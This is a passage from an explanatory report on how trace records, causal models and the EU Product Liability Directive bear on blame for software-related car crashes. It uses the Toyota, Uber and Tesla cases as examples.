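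The plaintiffs' two paid experts reached much harsher conclusions. Michael Barr, a software consultant, led a team that studied the source code in a secure room. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, assessed Toyota's development practices. Koopman later summarised the trial evidence in a public lecture, *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014). The function that calculated the throttle angle was about 1,300 lines long and had no plan for unit testing, which means testing it separately from the rest of the program. It scored 146 on a common measure of complexity that counts the independent routes through code. Engineers commonly regard anything above 50 as untestable.

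In a traceability matrix, the missing test plan would appear as an empty cell beside one of the most safety-critical functions in the car. Toyota might still have tested the function as part of the whole engine controller, or by driving the car. Such tests can find some faults but are unlikely to cover every path through the function's 1,300 lines of code. ISO 26262, which requires more thorough testing, did not yet exist.

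Barr also offered a theory of the crash. The engine computer ran several tasks, small programs that share a processor. He testified that corrupted memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the same task also ran several of the safeguards. This kind of corruption disappears when the driver switches off the ignition, so nobody could look for it in the wreck. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the Camry's main memory could detect and correct errors. If he was right, NASA's engineers had relied on a false record of how the memory worked for part of their analysis.

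The jury found for the plaintiffs in October 2013 and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which made punitive damages possible. The parties settled before the jury could set an amount, so no appeals court examined Barr's theory.

In *Embedded Software Under the Courtroom Microscope* (2016), David Cummings, a software engineer and consultant, examined the testimony and argued that the plaintiffs' theory of causation was not credible. His objection can stand even if everything the plaintiffs' experts said about Toyota's coding was true. A 1,300-line function with no unit test plan makes an undiscovered fault more likely, but it does not establish that corrupted memory opened the throttle in this crash.

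A jury in a civil case must still decide, and it needs to find only that an explanation is more likely than not. A company that cannot produce a test plan will therefore have difficulty arguing that its software worked. This may explain why poor development records helped the plaintiffs in court more than they could have helped an engineer find the fault.

### Uber in Tempe: a requirement nobody wrote

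On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, was fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone or award damages, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

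Investigators could tell from the car's data that its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road.

The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A matrix like the braking example would have had no row for this requirement. Neither the downward nor the upward check would find the omission, since each starts from something that already exists. A project could fill every cell and pass both checks even though its cars had no instructions for handling such a common event.

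The lack of a requirement for pedestrians outside crosswalks only partly explains the crash, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if Uber had written one, the software might not have applied it to her. Uber would also have needed to require the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, or to slow the car for an object it could not identify.

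Another part of the design resembled the invented function `suppress_repeat_brake`. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making test cars brake hard. The employee was supposed to react during the delay, but she had been looking at her phone, and the software did not sound an alert until about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. An engineer could have linked the delay to a sensible requirement about false alarms, but a reviewer would have had to connect it to the assumption that the employee was watching the road to see the danger.

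The NTSB named the Uber test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The sensor data left little doubt about what the car had done, so the disagreement was over how to divide responsibility between the driver and Uber, which had designed her job.

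### Benavides v. Tesla: data that one side could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system controls steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

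In the case against Tesla, the plaintiffs made two main arguments about Autopilot's design, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They argued that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for, and that its system for checking that drivers paid attention was inadequate. Tesla replied that the law and its owner's manual made the driver responsible, whether or not Autopilot was on. That argument had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to the terms in any manual.

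Much of the dispute was over a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, a record of what the car's cameras and software had detected just before the crash. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui reconstructed the file's history from court documents and testimony. Right after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the servers. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reported that a Tesla software engineer could not explain at the trial how this had happened.

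About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of them, the Autopilot unit, still held the snapshot. A technician copied some data for the investigator and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data that day. Switching the unit on can start automatic updates, which may overwrite deleted files.

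For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the two units from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot unit to see what it contained, but the hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from an exact copy instead, and within minutes he found the deleted data, along with Tesla's confirmation of the original upload. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along.

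The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make a video for the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and it plans a path straight through the truck. If the car held a speed of 62 miles per hour, or about 91 feet per second, these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact.

Both sides said the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching, and that Tesla would never have hidden such useful evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. These arguments are compatible, because an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, and a better system could have warned an inattentive one. The snapshot recorded what the software detected, but it could not show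 whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that road.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may well have influenced the punitive award. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". The plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla had concealed the data deliberately, while Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

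Electrek's coverage shows that Judge Michael A. Robinson issued an order in October 2025 sanctioning Tesla for "willful" violations in a different lawsuit over a death. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, mistakenly attributes that order to the trial judge, which gives a different impression of her ruling.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July 2026 Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in which they asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes (about $128 million). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby,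 led another brief supporting Tesla the same day, and its case page lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

### Which failures could better traces have exposed?

The clearest example is the 737 MAX. A simple automatic comparison would have shown that the safety assessment covered Revision C while the aircraft was about to fly with Revision E. Boeing could have found this mismatch before the first passenger flight, and finding it would have required no knowledge of aerodynamics. But the comparison could only have prompted someone to reopen the analysis. That person would still have had to question whether four seconds was a realistic reaction time for pilots.

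A trace matrix could also have exposed Toyota's missing unit test plan before the car went on sale. It is much less certain that the resulting tests would have found a fault that mattered in the Bookout crash. Unit tests are good at finding errors in a calculation, but in Barr's theory, corrupted memory stopped a whole task at a bad moment. To guard against that, Toyota would have needed a hazard analysis that considered the task's failure and linked it to a safeguard that did not depend on the same task.

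A link between Tesla's description of the roads that suited Autopilot and the code that switched it on would have shown that the software did not restrict Autopilot to those roads. But Tesla's manual left drivers to decide where to use the system, so the company had probably chosen not to enforce the limit. Better traces would then have been most useful for identifying who accepted the risk and what evidence they had. The traces might have given Tesla's managers a reason to reconsider, and if the managers did not, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had more evidence.

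No check of existing links could have found Uber's omission. Someone first had to think of a person crossing the road in the wrong place, perhaps by watching the streets where the cars would drive or by reading police reports of collisions. Once that hazard was on the list, a check could have found that a requirement was missing. The snapshot from McGee's car was useful for explaining what the software had detected, but it could not have prevented the crash because the car created it as he crashed. The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without it.

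## How does a trace help to decide what went wrong and who answers for it?

Even with complete records, an investigator has to answer several questions before concluding that a particular party should pay for a crash:

1. What did the car do?
2. What should it have done?
3. Where did development, approval or use go wrong?
4. Would the crash have happened anyway?
5. Who controlled the step that went wrong, and what did they know at the time?
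6. Does a law or a contract make them pay?

Logs and physical evidence mostly show what the car did. Trace links help to establish what it should have done, where things went wrong and who was in control. They are little help in deciding whether the crash would have happened anyway, and an investigator who skips that question may blame a supplier for a mistake that made no difference.

### Five possible findings

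Suppose a car with the invented emergency braking system hits a pedestrian. The carmaker is the integrator, which combines parts from several companies into one product. The approver is whoever accepted the safety evidence and authorised the release, such as the carmaker's safety manager or a regulator. The operator is the person who drives and maintains the car. The table lists five things the investigator might find.

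| Finding | Example | Records to compare | Who has to explain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | No requirement covers a second pedestrian just after the car has braked for the first | H-1 and SG-1 with the requirements below them; code without a requirement | Carmaker, which analysed the hazards; supplier, which added `suppress_repeat_brake` |
| Wrong requirement | A threshold of 1.4 seconds is too short on a wet road | SR-12 with SG-1 and with the minutes of the meeting | Whoever proposed the figure and whoever accepted it |
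| Code that departs from the requirement | The programmer typed 0.4 seconds | SR-12 with `decide_brake`, in the release the car was running | Supplier |
| Failed assumption | The owner drove with worn brakes | SR-12 with its recorded conditions of use, and the car's service history | Operator, and whoever relied on the assumption |
| Absent or misread test evidence | The approver took R-31, from release 4.2, as evidence about release 4.3 | SR-12 with T-31, R-31 and the baseline | Supplier's testers and the approver |

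A missing requirement is the hardest to find, because the investigator has to start from the accident, write a requirement that would have prevented it, and search the records for anything similar. Here `suppress_repeat_brake` is a clue, but Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks would not have left one.

A wrong requirement can also be difficult to tell from a failed assumption. At 60 km/h, a car that follows SR-12 has 20.8 metres left for braking, so it stops in time only if it can decelerate at about 6.7 metres per second squared or more. Rain or worn brakes can prevent that. If rain was the cause, the investigator would probably call SR-12 wrong, because SG-1 makes no exception for wet roads and every carmaker knows that people drive on them. But a carmaker can reasonably assume that owners replace worn brakes, at least if the manual tells them to.

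The carmaker could move this boundary by rewording SG-1. If the goal applied only to dry roads, SR-12 would be correct, and a crash in the rain would look like the driver's fault for using the system outside its limits. The investigator should therefore find out who added the limit and why, and whether anyone told drivers.

An investigator who finds poor test evidence should keep looking for another fault, because poor evidence leads to injury only by letting another fault reach the road. If the programmer typed 0.4 seconds, the supplier has to explain the mistake, its testers have to explain why T-31 could not detect it, and the approver has to explain why a pass seemed good evidence that the car would brake at the right moment.

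Kacianka and Pretschner's 2018 model treats a person or company as in control of a component, and therefore responsible for it, if they know about it and can do something to correct it. The supplier clearly meets both conditions for `suppress_repeat_brake`, but the carmaker meets them only if somebody told it that the function existed. A dated trace link or review record could show whether somebody did. Kacianka and Pretschner noted that in the Uber crash it was much easier to prove what the driver did than what Uber did and when it knew. Under their definition, however, a carmaker could avoid responsibility by never asking what is in its supplier's code, so a contract or a standard would have to oblige it to ask.

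### A fault may not be the cause

The link from SR-12 to `decide_brake` records that someone intended the function to meet the requirement. It doesn't show what the function did on the road or whether that affected the outcome.

Suppose the investigator finds the mistyped 0.4 in a car that hit someone on a dry road. The pedestrian had run out from behind a parked van when the car, travelling at 60 km/h, was 8.3 metres, or half a second, away. Correct software would have requested braking within 150 milliseconds, leaving 5.8 metres to brake, and the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 47 km/h. The faulty software took another tenth of a second to reach its threshold, so the car hit the pedestrian at about 51 km/h. The supplier's mistake therefore did not cause the collision, but it increased the impact speed by about 4 km/h. A medical expert would have to judge whether that made the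 injuries worse.

This reasoning uses a counterfactual test, which lawyers often call the "but-for" test. Under this test, the mistake caused the collision if the collision would not have happened without it. To apply the test, the investigator needs to know what to replace the mistake with. Requirements can provide this. SR-12 specifies 1.4 seconds, and the supplier agreed to that figure before the collision.

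*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) distinguishes cause, responsibility and blame. A cause is purely technical. An entity is responsible for an outcome if it would have prevented the outcome by acting normally, under an explicit definition of normal. Blame is a social process in which people apply their own idea of what is normal, which the blamed party may never have heard of. A requirement is an explicit, dated statement of normal behaviour. Without one, the investigator has to define normal behaviour after the accident, and the companies will probably dispute the definition.

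### Modelling two causes

Structural causal models make counterfactual tests more precise. The modeller takes the values of exogenous variables as given and uses an equation to calculate each endogenous variable from other variables. To test a possible cause, the modeller intervenes by replacing the equation for that variable with a different value, then recalculates everything that depends on it. For a question about a particular accident, they keep the exogenous variables at the values they had that day. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, proposed this method for cyber-physical systems because nobody can be accountable for an effect they did not cause.

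A small model can represent a crash with two faults. The car is travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road, and the pedestrian has been in view for more than two seconds. C is 1 if the code contains the mistyped threshold and 0 if it is correct. B is 1 if the owner has let the brakes wear until the car can decelerate at only 5 metres per second squared, and 0 if it can manage 9. K is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian. The laws of motion give the following results, assuming that the software takes the full 150 milliseconds:

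| | Good brakes (B = 0) | Worn brakes (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct threshold (C = 0)** | Stops about 5 metres short | Hits at 30 km/h |
| **Mistyped threshold (C = 1)** | Hits at 51 km/h | Hits at 55 km/h |

The equation is therefore K = C ∨ B, so K is 1 if C, B or both are 1. If the car had the mistyped threshold but good brakes, the investigator sets C to 0 and K becomes 0, so the supplier's mistake passes the but-for test.

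If both faults were present, the test identifies neither as a cause. With C set to 0, the worn brakes still lead to a collision, and with B set to 0, the mistyped threshold still does. The supplier and the owner can each correctly argue that the crash would have happened even without their own fault. Kacianka and Pretschner illustrate the same problem with a collision at an intersection between a driver who was texting and another who ran a red light.

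Lawyers and philosophers have proposed better tests. One counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. The mistyped threshold, the car's speed and the pedestrian's position are together enough to produce a collision even with good brakes, but the speed and position alone would not be. The mistyped threshold therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so do the worn brakes.

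Kacianka and Pretschner prefer a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which has three conditions. The proposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the cause must prevent the outcome, possibly while the investigator holds some other variables at their actual values. No smaller part of the proposed cause may meet both of these conditions. In the example, correcting either fault alone does not prevent the collision but correcting both does, so the cause is the pair of faults, and neither party can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

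Being able to hold variables at their actual values matters when one fault stops another from taking effect. Suppose a different bug kept the software from requesting any braking, in a car that also had worn brakes. The worn brakes would have failed to stop the car, but the software never applied them. The investigator can add a variable, F, for "the brakes came on but were too weak", which was 0 in this crash. With F held at 0, correcting the code prevents the collision but replacing the brakes does not, so the bug is now the only cause. To check that this model fits the crash, the investigator needs a log showing whether the software requested braking.

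The answer can also depend on which outcome the investigator asks about. Suppose the mistyped threshold and worn brakes were both present, and the investigator asks what caused a collision at more than 40 km/h. Correcting the threshold reduces the collision speed to 30 km/h, whereas replacing the brakes reduces it only to 51 km/h. The supplier's mistake now passes the ordinary but-for test and the worn brakes fail it, although the crash is the same. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner warn that modelling is highly subjective and that any conclusion holds only relative to the model. Writing the model down lets the supplier's expert see the 40 km/h cutoff and object to it.

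### What the models leave out

In their 2021 paper, Kacianka and Pretschner applied the method to a simplified version of the Uber crash. In their model, the car avoids the pedestrian if Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake or the safety driver changes its path. The driver's inaction is a cause if the design lets the driver take over, because a different action would then prevent the crash, but not if the driver has no influence on the car. Kacianka (2022), in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents the ability to rule out causes in this way as one of the method's benefits, and it would be valuable to a driver facing prosecution.

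But the model cannot represent the crash as it happened, because it has a single yes-or-no variable for Uber. "Yes" means the software changes the car's path and Volvo's brake is off, and "no" means the software does nothing and Volvo's brake is available. In the real crash, Uber had switched off the brake and its software also failed to avoid the pedestrian. Two variables would solve the problem and separate two decisions Uber had to answer for. Trace records could help a modeller notice the difference, because the decision to disable the brake and the design of the software should have separate entries.

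Engineers can also use causal models to choose what to log. Kacianka and colleagues consider a drone that crashes in weather in which its pilot had no permission to fly. In their model, an investigator can identify the pilot's effect on the crash from records of the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash, so they conclude that the drone's designers need not log the weather or the permission. Those four records are enough to establish cause, but without a record of the permission, nobody could show that the pilot broke a rule. The records needed to decide cause and fault overlap only partly, so engineers should plan for both.

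The hardest part is writing the equations, which Kacianka and colleagues call a major open challenge. The equations in the braking example are easy to write because they use simple physics and invented numbers. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a safety driver's attention depends on her training.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Companies could avoid some disputes by deciding before an accident which evidence will settle them. *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* (Le Métayer et al., 2011), written by lawyers and computer scientists, proposes that contracts include a mathematical function that takes a claim and an execution trace and returns the set of liable parties. An execution trace is a simplified version of the system's log, and is unrelated to the trace links between requirements and code.

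One example is a mobile phone that signs documents. One company provides the phone, another the signing application, and a third the smart card that checks the customer's PIN. A customer might claim that the phone displayed a different document from the one it signed. If the log does not confirm the claim, nobody is liable. If the log does confirm it, the application provider is liable when the application passed on a different document from the one it received, and the phone provider is liable otherwise. A customer might instead claim never to have seen a document. If the log confirms this, the card provider is liable when the card approved the signature without the right PIN, and the phone provider is liable otherwise. The phone provider might accept liability by default because it receives a large share of the revenue.

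A carmaker and its supplier could write a similar rule for SR-12. The supplier would pay if the log records a time to collision below 1.4 seconds and no request for full braking within 150 milliseconds, and the carmaker would pay otherwise. Under this rule, the supplier would pay for a crash caused by the mistyped threshold. The carmaker would pay for the crash on the wet road, and nobody would need to establish who first suggested 1.4 seconds.

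However, the rule only tests whether there was an error, so the supplier would also have to pay for the collision with the pedestrian who ran out from behind the van, which correct software could not have prevented. Le Métayer and colleagues suggest adding two tests of causality. An error is a necessary cause if the failure would not have happened without it, and a sufficient cause if the failure was unavoidable once the error had occurred. When the car has both the mistyped threshold and worn brakes, the threshold is a sufficient cause but not a necessary one. The companies would have to agree in advance whether a sufficient cause is enough to make the supplier pay.

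Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it. An injured pedestrian could still sue under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, though the companies could use the contract to divide the damages among themselves. Courts may also refuse to apply a contractual limit on liability if the company it protects is guilty of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Le Métayer and colleagues add that the parties may not accept a log stored on a device that one of them controls, as the dispute over Tesla's collision snapshot illustrates. They have proposed criteria for where to keep logs so that analyzing the logs leads to the same conclusion as analyzing the real events would, under stated assumptions about who might tamper with them. Even a trustworthy log may lack relevant information, such as the state of the brakes.

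*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also assigns evidence in advance, but for commitments made by AI agents. It uses a tree that records who must support a commitment with evidence and who is responsible for failures.

### Cross-examining a program

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to question a decision program after an accident, much as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. The tool, called soid, needs the program and its logs. It turns the logged values, such as the position of another car, into equations. It then turns the program's relevant behaviour into a logical formula using symbolic execution, which follows the possible routes through a program without fixing every input to one number. To answer the investigator's question, it uses a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true.

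The investigator can ask what the program did, what it might have done in different circumstances, or what it would have done in all of them. The solver answers a "might" question with a single example. For a "would" question, it either proves that the program always behaves that way or returns a case in which it doesn't. The investigator can use each answer to choose the next question.

In their example, a self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way. It has detected another car signalling a right turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car's behaviour is consistent with three different programs: a reasonable one that relied on the turn signal, an impatient one that ignored the risk, and one designed to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. Judson and colleagues distinguish them with two questions:

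| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might the car have stayed still if the turn signal had been different? | Yes | No | No |
| If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

The crash-seeking program would wait to lure the other car into its path. The difference could greatly affect the penalty because the law usually treats deliberate harm more severely than carelessness.

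In the braking example, an investigator could use SR-12 almost unchanged to ask the solver whether the software would request full braking within 150 milliseconds whenever the time to collision is below 1.4 seconds. With the mistyped threshold, the solver could return a counterexample at 0.9 seconds. Even with the right threshold, it could return a case in which the car had braked for someone else two seconds earlier, which would expose `suppress_repeat_brake`. The solver checks the code itself, which a trace link cannot do.

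Because the tool analyses the whole program, it can also find faults in how the parts fit together. Judson and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example in which a program misclassifies a patient's risk because it misuses the interface to a model. The model itself is correct, so someone who examined only the model would miss the fault.

Judson and colleagues argue that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie. Its maker can still supply an altered log or the wrong version of the program, so the investigator first has to match the program to the baseline installed in the car. The tool doesn't model how the surroundings would change after a decision. An investigator can use it to establish that correct software would have requested braking, but needs physics to find out whether the car would have stopped. Judson and colleagues tested their method on a car in simulated traffic, and they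 acknowledge that it takes much more computation than ordinary testing. They leave the final judgement of fault to the investigator.

### Does learned behaviour leave a responsibility gap?

All these methods assume that the investigator will find a person or company who can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this assumption may fail for machines that learn. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. But if the machine learns, they cannot in principle predict its future behaviour, so Matthias concluded that they cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

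Responsibility is also harder to assign when many people are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the difficulty grows as systems become more complex. Suppose a learned component in the braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying an umbrella. One company collected the images, another labelled them, a third trained the component, and the carmaker installed it, and each may have done its job reasonably well.

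The main reply is that people still made choices that somebody could have recorded, such as what the component had to recognise, which images to train it on, how many missed pedestrians were acceptable, and when to release it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) takes this approach, dividing duties among model developers, hardware manufacturers, integrators, operators and maintenance providers. It recommends recording who approved each change, which assumptions they reconsidered and what evidence supported continued operation.

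This reply is strong against the claim that nobody could have known. A carmaker can predict that the component will miss some pedestrians and measure roughly how often, even though it cannot predict which ones. Releasing it at that rate is as deliberate as choosing 1.4 seconds. The reply is weaker for a component that keeps learning after release, because the version that hit somebody may no longer resemble the one released. Even then, someone chose to let it keep learning and can explain what limits they set.

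Recorded choices therefore do much to close the gap in accountability, because there is somebody to question. They do less to close the gap in blame, because the records may show that every company made a sensible decision on the evidence it had, and it would then be unfair to blame any of them. This also happens with ordinary machines, and a legal system can still decide that one of the companies should pay. *Physical AI* says that its engineering duties do not determine legal liability.

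A list of choices may also be too long to show who was responsible. If forty people approved parts of the umbrella-blind component, each can blame somebody else. A partial remedy, from *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, is to write requirements that make one party accountable to another for a stated expectation under stated conditions. The carmaker could make the training company accountable for recognising partly hidden pedestrians, provided that the carmaker supplied suitable images. The two companies would then have to discuss partly hidden pedestrians, and perhaps umbrellas, before the release.

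Finally, the trace may be missing a choice that could have been recorded. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, points out that approving a change is a different act from commenting on it. If a log records both as a submitted review, nobody can tell from it who endorsed the change. The study also recommends that logs show whether an agent wrote a change, who approved it, and whether the writer and approver were the same party. If an agent both wrote and approved a change to `decide_brake`, the last human choice may have been to let agents approve their own work, possibly months earlier and for a different project.

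## How do liability rules use trace records?

Courts handle most product injury cases under negligence or strict liability. In a negligence case, the claimant (the injured person who sues) must show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker must then pay even if it was as careful as possible.

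Different records matter under each rule. In the braking example, the threshold of 1.4 seconds is too short for a wet road. In a negligence case, the meeting minutes would be the best evidence, because they would show whether anyone thought of rain and what they did about it. Under strict liability, a court could find the car defective without reading the minutes. It would need to know which release the car was running and how the car behaved, and would compare that behavior with how safe a car ought to be.

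The EU's strict liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products placed on the market (first supplied in the EU) or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a car first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), published in the Official Journal in May 2026, corrected the date.

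Two identical cars with the same software can therefore fall under different laws if the dealer sold one in November and the other in January. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. A carmaker would need to know which release it installed in each car, and when.

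Claims based on negligence or contract remain available under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a year later EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

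### When is software a defective product?

Article 4 of the Directive defines "product" to include software, which ends an old argument over whether software could be a product. The supplier of the braking software is now itself a manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, cites a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) under which courts should also treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a set of slides on the German bill from a medical technology association, lists firmware, applications and AI systems as products but excludes pure source code. A claimant who finds an error in the source code therefore still has to connect it to the program in the car.

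Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The manufacturer's requirements don't set this standard. Even if the software meets SR-12 and R-31 correctly records a pass, the car can still be defective because people are entitled to expect it to brake in the rain. Software that slightly exceeds the 150-millisecond limit may be safe enough.

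Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 matter for software:

- how the maker presented the product, including its instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release;
- the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that came after the sale;
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

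The last of these applies directly to emergency braking software. A line in the manual about wet roads would count in the carmaker's favour, but driving in the rain is foreseeable, and the pedestrian never saw the manual. The carmaker gets some protection when it improves the software. Release 4.2 is not defective merely because release 4.3 brakes earlier.

### How can a claimant get the records?

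The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The carmaker and its supplier hold nearly all the evidence about a braking threshold, so Article 9 of the Directive lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a police report and a witness who saw the car fail to slow down. Jones Day points out that "plausibility" has no definition, so national courts will have to decide how much is enough.

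The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. This could matter a lot for trace records, because a company could otherwise hand over an export of 100,000 links that no outsider can follow.

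EU countries' draft laws differ on what courts could order a defendant to produce. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the drafts. Under the Danish draft, courts could order a defendant to create new documents by compiling or organising information it already has. The Finnish draft limits orders to how the defendant presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for disobeying them. A Danish court could therefore make a carmaker assemble a trace matrix from scattered files, but a Finnish court probably could not. The Danish claimant would have reason to be wary of such a matrix, because the defendant would be drawing its links during the lawsuit.

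Article 10 lists situations in which a court must presume part of the claimant's case, leaving the defendant to disprove it. The court presumes a defect in any of these three:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory legal safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

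Failing to comply with ISO 26262 would not by itself trigger the presumption about legal requirements, because the standard is voluntary. The claimant could still use the failure as evidence of the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In the case of the mistyped 0.4 seconds and the pedestrian who ran out from behind a van, the court would presume that the typing error caused the collision, because collisions are typical of late braking. The carmaker could rebut this by using the car's log and SR-12 to show that a car with correct software would still have hit the pedestrian. It would find it harder to show that the extra 4 km/h of impact speed did no harm.

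Another presumption applies in complex cases. If the claimant shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it even after disclosure, the court must presume it. This might help claims like Barr's theory in the Toyota case, which involved memory corruption that disappeared when the ignition was switched off. The effect of the presumptions is disputed. Jones Day reports that Sweden sees them as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, although EU legislators apparently never intended one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, finds that Finland and Sweden have also used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether the Directive allows it.

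### Which record does each defence need?

A defendant can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. The table lists the four defences that depend most on trace records, with invented examples.

| Defence | What the defendant must prove | Records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later defect, 11(1)(c) | The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market | The baseline and test results for the car as delivered; its service history | A garage refitted the camera at the wrong angle |
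| Undiscoverable defect, 11(1)(e) | Nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific and technical knowledge at the time | Dated hazard analyses, research reviews, test results and field reports | A camera coating fogs in a way unknown to science |
| Integrator's design or instructions, 11(1)(f) | The defect is due to the design of the finished product or its maker's instructions | Each version of SR-12, with who proposed, questioned and accepted it | The carmaker insisted on 1.4 seconds |
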